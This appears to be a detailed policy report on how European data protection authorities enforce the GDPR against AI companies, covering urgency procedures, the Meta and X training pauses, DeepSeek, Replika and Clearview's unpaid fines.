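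Without this power, a lead authority could shield a company by leaving awkward questions out of its investigation. But the ruling came on 29 January 2025, more than two years after the Board's order and almost seven years after the complaints. The Board lists the cases as closed, with no appeal.

### WhatsApp's right to sue the Board

WhatsApp asked the General Court to annul the Board's 2021 ruling. In December 2022, the court refused to hear the case because it considered the ruling only a step toward the Irish decision, which WhatsApp should challenge in an Irish court.

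WhatsApp appealed to the Court of Justice and won on 10 February 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) explains that the decision was the Board's final position and that Ireland could not depart from it. The decision therefore changed WhatsApp's legal position directly, so WhatsApp could challenge it. The Court sent the case back to the General Court, which must now examine whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

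The reasoning is hard to fault. If the Board can raise a fine by €175 million or more, the company paying it should be able to contest the increase before a court with power to annul it. An Irish court cannot declare the act of an EU body invalid and would have had to refer the question to the EU courts in Luxembourg anyway. The drawback is that a company can now challenge the same fine in two places, in Luxembourg over the Board's part and in Dublin over Ireland's, and Ireland can collect the money only after the Irish courts confirm the fine.

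The ruling also revives the prospects of other challenges to the Board's dispute decisions. The Board's annual report lists six more as ongoing, brought by Meta companies and TikTok. Together with WhatsApp's case, these cover seven of the nine disputes, including all three in the table above. At the time of that report, the EU courts had not ruled on the merits of any of them, so the legality of the Board's increases was still unsettled. The Board has to defend these cases with a secretariat and support staff of 47 and a yearly budget of €8.8 million.

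### Asking the Board a general question

Authorities can also bring a disagreement to the Board before anyone has drafted a decision. Under Article 64, any national authority, the Board's chair or the Commission can ask for an opinion on a question that is general or affects more than one country. The Board has eight weeks to answer, or fourteen if the question is complex, and decides by simple majority.

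The most important opinion for AI companies is Opinion 28/2024. Ireland asked for it in September 2024, after Meta paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' posts. The authorities had no common position on whether a trained model contains personal data. That summer, Hamburg's authority had argued that a language model does not store any. If that view applied everywhere, a person could not demand that a company correct or delete anything in the model itself.

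On 17 December 2024, the Board answered that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone, using any means they are reasonably likely to use, could extract the personal data of people in the training material or obtain it through ordinary questions. The developer must document why its model meets this test. A model that outputs a private person's telephone number when asked would probably fail.

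The Board also accepted that "legitimate interest" can justify training and using a model. Italy's authority had left this question to Ireland in the OpenAI case six weeks earlier. The developer must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot to help users. It must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it. The interests of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh its own, which depends partly on whether they could have expected this use. Someone who posts on a public forum may expect strangers to read the post, but not necessarily that a company will train a model on it.

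The last question was what happens to a model whose developer trained it unlawfully. Authorities can fine the developer or order it to delete the training data and, in serious cases, the model. A company that builds a product on someone else's model should first check whether the developer acted lawfully. But if the developer has truly anonymized the model, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, and the earlier breach does not make later use unlawful.

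The opinion leaves authorities to decide whether a particular model is anonymous and whether a particular company passes the legitimate interest test. It also doesn't cover the stricter rules on sensitive data, although text collected from the open internet to train models almost inevitably contains some. Two authorities can apply the same tests to the same model and disagree, and they would then have to return to the procedures in Articles 60 and 65.

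Unlike a binding decision, an opinion does not lead to a company having to pay anything, and so far no company has managed to challenge an opinion directly. Meta tried to challenge an earlier one, on services that make users either accept tracking or pay, but the General Court dismissed the action in April 2025. Meta has appealed. National authorities have less freedom to ignore an opinion, because Article 65 allows the Board to issue a binding decision against an authority that does not follow it.

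An authority can seek an opinion without waiting for a draft decision, which avoids the main weakness of dispute resolution. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities did this for the question of making users pay or accept tracking, even though Meta's lead authority was Ireland's. But an opinion can only set out how authorities should judge a practice, so someone still has to investigate the company.

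### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU responded to years of complaints about delay by adopting Regulation 2025/2518, the European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027, according to eucrim's *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*.

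| Stage | GDPR | From April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead authority sends out a draft | No deadline | 15 months after accepting the case, or up to 27 if complex; 12 months in simple cases |
| Others object to the draft | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Lead authority revises the draft or refers the case | No deadline | 3 months |
| Others object to a revised draft | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Board decides | 1 month, plus 1 month, plus 2 weeks | The same, after up to 4 weeks to check the objections and 2 weeks to hear the company |
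| Final decision after the Board's ruling | 1 month | 1 month |
| Final decision if nobody objects | No deadline | 1 month |

These limits still allow a case to take more than three years. If someone complains to the Dutch authority about an Irish-based chatbot on 3 May 2027, the Dutch authority has six weeks to pass the complaint on, and the Irish authority has six weeks to accept the case. If the Irish authority then uses its full 27 months and every later stage also takes as long as the rules allow, the final decision comes in July 2030. By then, the provider will have replaced the model behind the chatbot several times.

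Missing a deadline does not make a decision invalid either. Article 14 of the regulation expressly provides for this, which is sensible because a company could otherwise escape a fine by dragging out the investigation. The regulation instead puts pressure on authorities in two other ways. A court must consider missed deadlines when a complainant sues an authority for failing to handle a complaint. And if the lead authority extends its time for the draft and still fails to produce one, another authority that had warned of a need to act can impose temporary measures in its own country without having to prove urgency.

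The regulation also makes authorities debate the scope of an investigation at the start. Within three months of accepting a case, the lead authority must send the others a summary of the facts, the legal issues and the intended scope. The others have four weeks to comment, or six if the lead authority extends the period. If the authorities cannot agree on the scope of a case that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the Board to settle it urgently. Under these rules, the dispute over Meta's use of sensitive data would have come to a vote within months of the complaints.

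In return, the concerned authorities lose some of their power to object later. If they agree on the scope, or none of them comments on it in time, they can reopen it only in limited circumstances, such as when the lead authority failed to investigate what they had agreed or when new facts show the draft would put people's rights at significant risk. Suppose nobody asks Ireland in the first weeks to look at a chatbot's voice recordings, and its draft two years later does not mention them. The other authorities could then object to the omission only if new facts showed such a risk. This suits well-staffed authorities that can judge a complicated AI product from a summary, but smaller ones may not notice what is missing until they see the draft.

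The rules on investigations apply only to complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, so the OpenAI files that reached Dublin in 2024 have no deadline for a draft decision. If Ireland writes one and other authorities object, the new rules on disputes will apply to any referral after that date.

### When there is no draft to dispute

The three Meta cases show that concerned authorities can overturn a lenient draft, sometimes when very few of them object. They had no comparable power over the years Ireland spent on each case before issuing a draft. In all three cases, that work took more than twice as long as everything that followed, including the Board's vote, so faster voting would not have prevented most of the delay.

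In September 2026 Ireland fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. Duball reports in *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* that the conduct ran from May 2018 to February 2020 and that the investigation began in 2020. A concerned authority that thought the practice harmful in 2021 had no draft decision to object to, but it could offer help, ask Ireland to act or try the urgency procedure.

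A lead authority can also close a complaint by settling it. The new regulation allows this when the complaint concerns a person's own rights, such as a request for a copy of their data, and the company has put the matter right. The lead authority may then send the other authorities a short draft recording the settlement. Only the complainant, not the other authorities, may object, and must do so within four weeks. That is reasonable for one person's request, but some complaints, like the Dutch one against OpenAI, also concern the legal basis for training. The lead authority can still pursue that question after a settlement, but the other authorities cannot force it to by objecting to the settlement.

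## Emergency measures and how long they last

A concerned authority that can't wait years for a draft decision may use the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR. It can impose temporary measures in its own territory and ask the Board for a lasting ruling that covers all of Europe. The Board has extended a national ban this way only once. In the main AI cases, the lead authority, Ireland, obtained the pause itself by negotiating with the company or taking it to court.

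### What Article 66 requires

To skip the usual cooperation and act at once, the authority must show exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights and freedoms. It must also promptly give its reasons to the other concerned authorities, the Board and the Commission. Suppose a Dublin-based chatbot provider starts showing users' conversations to strangers. Denmark's authority could order it to stop doing this to people in Denmark, but the order would not protect anyone in Sweden and would last at most three months.

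If the authority thinks final measures are also urgent, it can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. IAPP's *Urgency Procedure* notes that any authority can also go to the Board when another has failed to act appropriately in an urgent case. The Board decides by simple majority, so 14 of the 27 national votes are enough, compared with 18 in an ordinary dispute. It has two weeks to decide, but under its rules of procedure that period begins only when the file is complete, and in practice the wait has been about twice as long.

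Article 61 can spare an authority from having to prove urgency, the hardest part of the test. If the authority sends the lead authority a formal request for assistance and receives no proper answer within a month, the law presumes that the matter is urgent. From April 2027, an authority will sometimes have a similar advantage when the lead authority misses its extended deadline for a draft.

### Hamburg in 2021 and Norway in 2023

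In January 2021 WhatsApp announced new terms that allowed it to share more data with its owner, Facebook, when users contacted businesses. Fortune (2021) reported that Ireland accepted WhatsApp's promise that the change would not affect users in the EU. Hamburg's authority was not satisfied and opened a case on 13 April. On 10 May, five days before the deadline for users to accept the terms, it banned Facebook from using the data of German WhatsApp users for its own purposes.

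Hamburg then asked the Board for a ban across Europe. The members voted at a remote meeting on 12 July on a draft that offered alternative outcomes, according to the minutes of the EDPB's *52nd Plenary meeting* (2021). They refused the ban because Hamburg had demonstrated neither an infringement nor urgency, according to the EDPB's public statement (2021).

WhatsApp's terms suggested that Facebook might be using the data for its own purposes, but terms only show what a company reserves the right to do, and nobody had established what Facebook was doing. The Board still saw a "high probability of infringements" (Agence Europe, *EDPB Committee urges Irish authority to investigate WhatsApp's new data privacy policy*, 2021) and told Ireland to investigate as a priority. It also found that the new terms were too similar to the old ones to create urgency on their own. Hamburg could not rely on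 the presumption in Article 61 either, because it had not shown that Ireland had failed to answer a formal request.

Norway's case concerned behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on what people do online. In December 2022 the Board had ruled that Meta could not use its contract with users as the legal ground for this advertising. In April 2023 Meta switched to "legitimate interest" as the ground for most of it. On 4 July the Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that legitimate interest could not justify such advertising without users' consent.

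Ten days later Norway's authority banned Meta from using either ground for behavioural advertising to people in Norway. The ban ran from 4 August to 3 November, and from 14 August Meta faced a penalty of one million kroner (roughly €90,000) for each day it failed to comply. Meta asked an Oslo court to stop the ban and lost. Norway then took the matter to the Board, where it has a seat but no vote because it is in the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU.

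On 27 October the Board told Ireland to ban the practice across the EEA within two weeks, according to EFDPO's *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023). Ireland did so on 10 November, the last day allowed.

| | Hamburg against Facebook, 2021 | Norway against Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| National order | 10 May | 14 July |
| Request to the Board | 7 June, day 28 | 28 September, day 76 |
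| Board's ruling | 12 July, day 63 | 27 October, day 105 |
| Time from request to ruling | 35 days | 29 days |
| Final Irish measure | None | 10 November, day 119 |

Norway won mainly because the law was already settled. The Board had rejected one of Meta's grounds and the Court of Justice had rejected the other, and Meta was open about which grounds it was using. The Board only had to decide whether Europeans should wait any longer for Ireland to enforce those rulings. Norway also had the presumption of urgency that Hamburg lacked, because it had sent Ireland a formal request in May and received no adequate reply in time.

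Even in this successful case, the protection lapsed for a time. Norway's ban expired on 3 November, and the Irish ban did not take effect until a week after Ireland notified Meta of it. By then Meta had begun offering Europeans a choice between consenting to tracking and paying for a subscription, so the ban applied to legal grounds that Meta was already abandoning. The dispute shifted to whether people can make such a choice freely, and Norway, Hamburg and the Netherlands later asked the Board for an opinion on that question.

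The Article 66 procedure can speed up enforcement of a rule that courts and regulators have already applied to the same conduct. It works poorly against a newly released AI product, because the authority usually has to find out first what the company is doing.

The Board issued no further urgent binding decisions through 2025, but national authorities have used the first half of the procedure on their own. In March 2024 Spain's authority ordered Worldcoin, a project that scans irises to give people a digital identity, to stop collecting data in Spain. Shortly before the three months ran out, the company promised not to resume there until the end of the year or until its lead authority in Bavaria had decided the case. The Bavarian authority issued its decision in December.

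In May 2024 Spain also stopped Meta from launching two features for the European Parliament elections. The features would have shown users information about voting and collected data about them. The time limit did not matter here because the election was over within days. A three-month local ban can be enough when the harm is tied to a date, but few harms from AI products are tied to one.

Italy issued its 2023 order against ChatGPT under its ordinary powers, so the three-month limit did not apply and the order does not belong on this list.

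### Ireland takes X to court

A lead authority doesn't need Article 66, because it is already competent for the company's processing throughout the Union. In Ireland, section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 allows the regulator to ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people urgently need protection. The regulator first used this power in August 2024, against the social network X. No lead authority had taken such action before, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

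On 7 May 2024, X began using the public posts of European users to train Grok, an AI model made by its sister company xAI. Data sharing was on by default. Users could opt out, but X did not fully introduce an improved opt-out until July. Ireland claimed that X had refused to stop or to delay the next version of Grok. The Journal (2024) reported that X denied breaking the law and called the orders Ireland wanted "draconian".

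The hearing on 8 August showed how hard it is to argue about training data at short notice. X complained that it had received the court papers only two days earlier and would need complex technical evidence to defend itself. It also said it had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. Pinsent Masons' *Irish proceedings remind firms of data protection obligations when developing AI* (2024), a law firm's account of the hearing, records Ireland's reply that "processing" in the GDPR covers much more than storing data. Ireland accepted that the opt-out was adequate from July onwards but objected to the data X had already taken.

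X blamed a technical error for the late opt-out. The judge did not think this explanation was good enough for a technology company. She considered the matter urgent because X had collected data for months without the improved safeguards and was still using it for training.

The judge did not have to decide whether the training was lawful. X agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September it made the undertaking permanent, promising that the data "shall be deleted and not processed", and its lawyer told the court that X had already deleted it. The court then struck out the case with Ireland's consent. X gave the first undertaking 93 days after the training began and the permanent one 27 days later.

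This compares well with Article 66 in speed and reach. One regulator protected users in every EEA country, the result has no expiry date, and breaking an undertaking to a court can have serious consequences. But the terms reported by The Journal cover only twelve weeks of processing and did not settle whether X could train on Europeans' later posts.

noyb, which had complained about the training in several countries, pointed out that nobody had ruled on legality. It also asked what had happened to European data already inside X's systems and how X could separate it from other data, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch 'illegal' AI training plan*. noyb campaigns for a rule that companies must ask for consent before training, so no settlement short of that would have satisfied it. Its questions were fair all the same, and the published terms do not answer them.

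On 11 April 2025, 246 days after going to court, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into the training of Grok on public posts. The inquiry was still gathering information at the end of that year, according to the Commission's annual report for 2025. By then, almost twenty months after the training began, it had not produced a draft decision, whereas the emergency court action had produced a result in a day.

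### Meta's year-long pause and the German objections

Ireland had obtained a larger concession from Meta two months before the X case, without going to court. Meta planned to train its language model on public posts and photographs from adults on Facebook and Instagram, and gave Europeans until 26 June 2024 to opt out. noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries and asked them to use the urgency procedure. On 14 June Ireland announced that Meta had agreed to pause. *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* (Privacy Laws & Business) reports that Hamburg's authority supported the Irish action.

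The pause lasted 347 days, until 27 May 2025. During that time the Board issued its opinion on AI models, which Ireland had requested on the day the X case ended. Meta changed its plan on Ireland's advice. It gave users longer notice and an easier-to-use objection form, and told them how to make old posts private to keep them out of training. It also added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the model's output.

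The pause led to real improvements, including a better form for objecting, but Meta still used public posts unless people objected and did not have to ask for consent. The Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, which is sceptical about European enforcement in general, counts this as a success, but it overstates the change when it finds little resemblance between the final conditions and Meta's original proposal.

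Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was careful not to endorse the result. Its annual report for 2025 states that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data, which contradicts the headline of Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training* (2025). The DPC required Meta to report on whether the safeguards worked. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published in May, gave October as the expected date for Meta's report. The annual report describes Meta's report as due once the company had completed a training run with European data.

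A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction to stop Meta from resuming the training, and the court refused it on 23 May 2025. After a preliminary examination, the judges considered that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its model and no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. They took into account Meta's safeguards and users' chance to object, and noted that Ireland had not acted to stop the training. They also rejected an argument based on the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine data from different services.

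Hamburg's authority had meanwhile started its own urgency procedure to keep data from Germany out of the training for three months. It dropped the case on 27 May, the day training began. It explained that authorities should look for a common European position, and that a measure limited to Germany was the wrong way to resolve their differences.

Hamburg had a weak legal case. It had lost before the Board in 2021 because the facts were too weak, and this time the lead authority had already worked on the case for a year and a German court had just provisionally found the training lawful. Even if Hamburg had succeeded, it would have delayed the use of German posts only until late August. Meta could have trained on other users' posts in the meantime and added the German posts later.

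### Grok Bot and private messages

AI agents raise a new version of the same problem for Ireland. An agent may need access to its user's email or messages, which also contain information about the people who wrote them. Those people may not know the agent exists, in which case they can hardly opt out.

In November 2026 an Irish regulator asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. A request was enough this time, possibly because of X's experience in court two years earlier, although nothing published shows why it agreed.

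On 4 December Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that the problem went beyond X. Several companies, which it did not name, had planned to train models on data their agents extracted from private message services. The commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) reported "clear commitments" that this would not happen. It also said that training on private communications does not comply with the GDPR, a firmer position than the commission had taken in public on Meta's use of public posts.

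Ireland reached these commitments within weeks, and for the companies that had only made plans, it acted before the harm occurred. An ordinary inquiry could not have done that. But a press statement is not legally binding, and a company that did not take part in the talks could train on private messages and argue that no authority had ever decided the question. Ireland also withheld the companies' names, so users can't find out which ones made the commitments, and an outside researcher who found signs of a breach would not know whether the company had made one.

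Ireland's Data Protection Commission also holds such talks routinely before products launch. The commission calls this supervision, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes it as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI told the commission about ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flights or book a restaurant for its user. After a technical demonstration, the commission asked for clearer warnings, and OpenAI added them before the European launch in July. LinkedIn cut back the data it planned to use for training after a similar review.

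These talks are probably the most useful protection in the record, because changing a product before launch prevents an emergency. They work only if the company comes forward, and their content is mostly private. Unlike in formal cases, the Board also provides no check on a lenient recommendation.

### An interim order under competition law

Competition authorities also use emergency powers against AI providers, and the three-month limit does not apply to them. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude companies whose main product on the service was a general AI chatbot. The change threatened to remove ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot from WhatsApp, where Meta was promoting its own assistant. Existing chatbots had until 15 January 2026 to leave.

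In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The authority believed that excluding rivals from such a widely used service could seriously and irreparably harm competition before it reached a final decision. Under EU rules, such an interim order can last until that decision. Meta complied by exempting users with Italian telephone numbers, so in January they could still use a rival chatbot that users in Austria had lost.

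The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December, covering the whole EEA except Italy to avoid duplicating the Italian case. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta its preliminary objections and said it intended to impose interim measures too. In March, before the Commission adopted an order, Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year in return for a fee.

The Commission's procedure was slower than Italy's but had a wider effect, and Meta responded to the threat of an order before the Commission had issued one. The Commission can act against a company directly and protect everyone at once. Data protection law has no equivalent, because the Board can only tell the lead authority to act. The Commission rarely uses this power. Before the WhatsApp case, it had ordered interim measures only once under the current competition rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom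 in 2019.

### When the model has already learned from the data

In the AI training cases, companies paused or changed their plans, but no authority or court made a final finding on whether the training was lawful. The closest was the Cologne judgment, which was a preliminary view in favour of the company. Companies have good reason to settle on these terms. X, for example, gave up a set of posts that it described as a tiny fraction of the total and avoided a ruling that might have applied to everything it trained on afterwards. Regulators get faster results this way, but without a final ruling, the next company can raise the same arguments again.

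Timing matters more in these cases than in most data protection disputes because training is hard to undo. Training on a post adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and deleting the post afterwards does not reverse the change. The only sure way to remove the post's influence is to retrain the model without it, which can cost a frontier provider many millions of euros. Cheaper techniques try to make a model "unlearn" particular information, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains.

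Meta paused before training began, which prevented the use of the data for almost a year. X paused three months after training had begun. The judge had remarked that X was using the collected posts to train an early version of Grok, but the reported undertaking covers only the posts and does not mention any model trained on them, so it is unclear whether such a model is restricted. The same uncertainty applies to any data Grok Bot had gathered by November 2026.

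A late pause still has some value, because developers replace their models often and data that a company has deleted cannot go into the next one. A filter on a model's answers may reduce the risk that it reveals someone's telephone number. But neither remedy removes the advantage a company gained by training on data it had no right to use. To do that, an authority would have to fine the company or order it to delete the model, which the Board's opinion allows in serious cases. Deleting a frontier model over 0.001% of a network's posts would be hard to defend as proportionate, so a company takes a limited risk if it trains before negotiating.

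A national emergency measure has different limits for dangerous capabilities than for data protection. Withdrawing a hosted chatbot stops people from using it, however the provider trained it, so a pause can still help. A ban that covers only Norway protects Norwegians from what the chatbot does with their data, but it would not stop someone in another country from using the same chatbot to attack a Norwegian hospital.

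## Providers with no office in the Union

In October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against the American company Scale AI with the data protection authorities of France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Scale AI runs Outlier, a platform on which more than 900,000 freelancers write prompts and rank answers to train other companies' models. noyb accuses the company of tracking these workers and forcing them through biometric identity checks (*AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, 2026). *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has no base in the EU. It therefore has no lead authority, and each of the four authorities can investigate and fine it separately, as happened to Clearview.

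### What a representative can be made to do

Article 27 of the GDPR requires a company with no office in the Union to appoint a representative in an EU country where some of the people whose data it uses live. The exemption for occasional, low-risk processing is unlikely to cover a public chatbot. The representative may be a law firm or a specialist service company, and authorities and users can write to it instead of to the company abroad.

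A&L Goodbody's *EDPB publishes finalised Guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR*, a law firm's summary of the Board's guidance, explains that authorities can hold a representative directly liable only for its own duties, which are to keep records of the company's data processing and answer authorities' requests for information. Suppose a chatbot provider in Singapore appoints a law firm in Lisbon as its representative. Portugal's authority can demand the records from the firm and send it the charges against the provider, but it can't make the firm pay the provider's fine or switch off the chatbot.

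A representative gives regulators someone to deliver documents to, but does not help them enforce their decisions. Failing to appoint a representative is a further breach, but the penalty is another fine, which may have little effect if the company is already ignoring fines. The AI Act has its own rules on representatives for foreign model providers.

### DeepSeek in Italy, Germany and South Korea

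Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its release in January 2025. Italy's Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it how they used personal data. The companies replied on 30 January that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory". The same day, it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

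D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* notes that the order was a "definitive" limitation with immediate effect. According to Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, the order, like the one in the ChatGPT case, was based on Article 58, an ordinary power with no three-month limit. It is unclear whether the order still stands. Its practical effect is also uncertain, because a company that rejects an authority's jurisdiction is unlikely to carry out its orders. Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns* reported that the Garante also asked the Italian government to block the app.

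On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). That article lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, and the platform must then examine the notice and decide what to do.

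Both notices went to Irish subsidiaries, which European regulators can reach far more easily than an office in Hangzhou. The notices were not orders, however, and it is unclear what Apple and Google decided. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this approach makes the two companies judge complicated data protection disputes, and that an app could be "illegal" in one country and acceptable in the next. The objection has some force, although Berlin had already reached its own legal conclusion, which gave the companies a starting point. A more basic weakness is that Apple and Google can disagree with Berlin and keep the app.

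The Star's *Berlin data protection authority joins moves against DeepSeek* (2025) listed South Korea, Taiwan and Australia among the countries already taking action against DeepSeek. The clearest result was in South Korea, where DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 at the request of the Personal Information Protection Commission. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website remained open.

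The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without consent. It told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had passed to one Chinese company, establish a proper legal basis for transfers abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April, about ten weeks after they stopped. DeepSeek had no office in Seoul or Rome, but in South Korea it appointed a local agent and negotiated. The Korean measure also made clear how DeepSeek could return to the market, which may have encouraged it to cooperate.

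In February 2025, the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT taskforce and planned a quick response team for urgent matters. The dozen or so European authorities with open cases can compare evidence in the taskforce, but the taskforce can't issue a decision against DeepSeek. Italy's order was based on DeepSeek's failure to explain what it did with data, while Berlin's notice concerned transfers to China. DeepSeek could therefore satisfy one authority and still be in breach according to the other. If DeepSeek opened an EU office, these cases might all have to move to one country under the Court of Rome's reasoning.

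### Removing an app does not remove the model

DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can run the models on their own machines or rent a copy from another company. Removing DeepSeek's app from a store stops new installations of the app, but neither that nor blocking DeepSeek's website affects these copies.

This matters little for Berlin's complaint. If a hospital in Munich runs the model on its own servers, the patients' data stays in Munich and never reaches DeepSeek, so the downloaded model may even be the safer choice in this respect. The hospital becomes responsible for complying with the GDPR, and the Bavarian authority can inspect it.

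The position is reversed for dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack can download a copy, remove its safeguards and use it without leaving a record with the provider. An authority could order a website in the Union to stop distributing the files, but people who already have them can keep using and sharing them. A regulator concerned about what a model can do would therefore have to act before the developer publishes the weights, which none of the measures against DeepSeek did.

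### Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot from Luka, a company in San Francisco. In February 2023, eight weeks before the order against ChatGPT, the Garante told Luka to suspend the service in Italy because of risks to children. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine, having found that Luka lacked a legal basis for using people's data and had no system for verifying ages, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

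The Garante also ordered Luka to bring its processing into line with the GDPR. EDPB's *AI* records that the Garante left the legal basis of the underlying model throughout its life cycle, including training, to a separate case. Garante's *AI* (2025) notes that the fine was already under appeal when the Garante announced it. It is unclear how the appeal or the second investigation ended.

Luka responded to the regulator through the courts, so the Replika case is a better guide than Clearview to how a consumer AI company might behave. The Garante took more than two years to get from the suspension to the fine, even though it had no lead authority to wait for and no objections to answer. This weakens the argument that the one-stop-shop makes data protection enforcement slow.

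### Clearview's unpaid fines

The Clearview AI case is the longest-running test of what authorities can do when a company has no office in the Union. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* gives the dates of the French, Italian and Greek decisions, and Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* covers the Dutch one.

| Country | Penalty | Latest known stage |
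|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million, February 2022 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Greece | €20 million, July 2022 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| France | €20 million, October 2022; €5.2 million, May 2023 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, announced September 2024; up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | Unpaid in April 2025; Clearview can no longer appeal |
| Britain | £7.5 million, May 2022 | Court of Appeal hearing in October 2026 |
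| Australia | Order to stop collecting images and delete them, 2021 | Regulator ended its pursuit in 2024 |

The European fines come to €95.7 million, or just over €100 million with the full Dutch penalty. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. France penalized the company a second time for ignoring its first decision, and Clearview ignored the second penalty as well.

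Regulators had difficulty even notifying Clearview of a fine. The company never appointed a representative in the Union, which the Dutch authority treated as a separate breach. Greece sent its decision through the consulate in New York, but nobody came to collect it. Italy also tried consular delivery, and its state lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that in April 2025 a member of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, hoped the US Federal Trade Commission would help deliver the papers and that an American judge might then enforce the decision.

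According to Solomon, a study for the Board warned that many countries, including the United States, do not treat foreign administrative fines as binding, and that collecting them usually requires a treaty. No such treaty covers these fines. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" Clearview and did not expect to be paid. In February 2026 the Board published a report on cooperation with regulators outside the European Economic Area. According to Captain Compliance, a company that sells privacy software, the report found that this cooperation still relies mostly on informal tools.

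Britain and Australia, whose inquiries Fortune (2021) mentioned, began investigating Clearview jointly in 2020. This saved them some duplicated work, but each had to issue its own decision under its own law. In August 2024, Australia's regulator announced that it would spend no more resources on the company, although it had no confirmation that Clearview had complied.

A British tribunal ruled in October 2023 that Clearview's activities were within the territorial reach of data protection law but outside its subject matter, because the company served foreign law enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people in Britain, and that working for foreign governments did not exempt a private company, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview received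 permission to appeal in December 2025.

The Court of Appeal scheduled its hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three questions before it, relying on a summary by Privacy International, which supports the regulator:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour
- if not, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers
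- whether such processing is exempt when the customers are foreign states

The second question matters to any AI company whose customers use its product to watch people in a country where the company does not operate. Even if the regulator wins on jurisdiction, the first tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified, more than four years after the regulator imposed it.

Clearview has argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This is plausible, since its former chief executive said that nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is French. If the company can't identify one country's residents, it may have to delete far more data than that country's order covers. The deletion orders may therefore threaten it more than the fines do, if any authority can enforce them.

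Some regulators and campaigners have turned their attention to the company's managers. The Dutch authority confirmed to Solomon that it was examining whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. noyb's criminal complaint in Austria relies on Article 84 of the GDPR, which lets countries create further penalties, and on an Austrian law that makes certain data protection breaches a crime. Managers could be imprisoned if convicted, and prosecutors can use EU-wide procedures. It is unclear whether either effort has progressed.

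### Acting through other companies

When a provider won't cooperate, an authority can turn to the companies that connect the provider to its users. Authorities have tried this less often than the number of available methods suggests.

| Lever | Known use in these cases | Result | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | Berlin's notice about DeepSeek | Unclear | Website, copies already installed |
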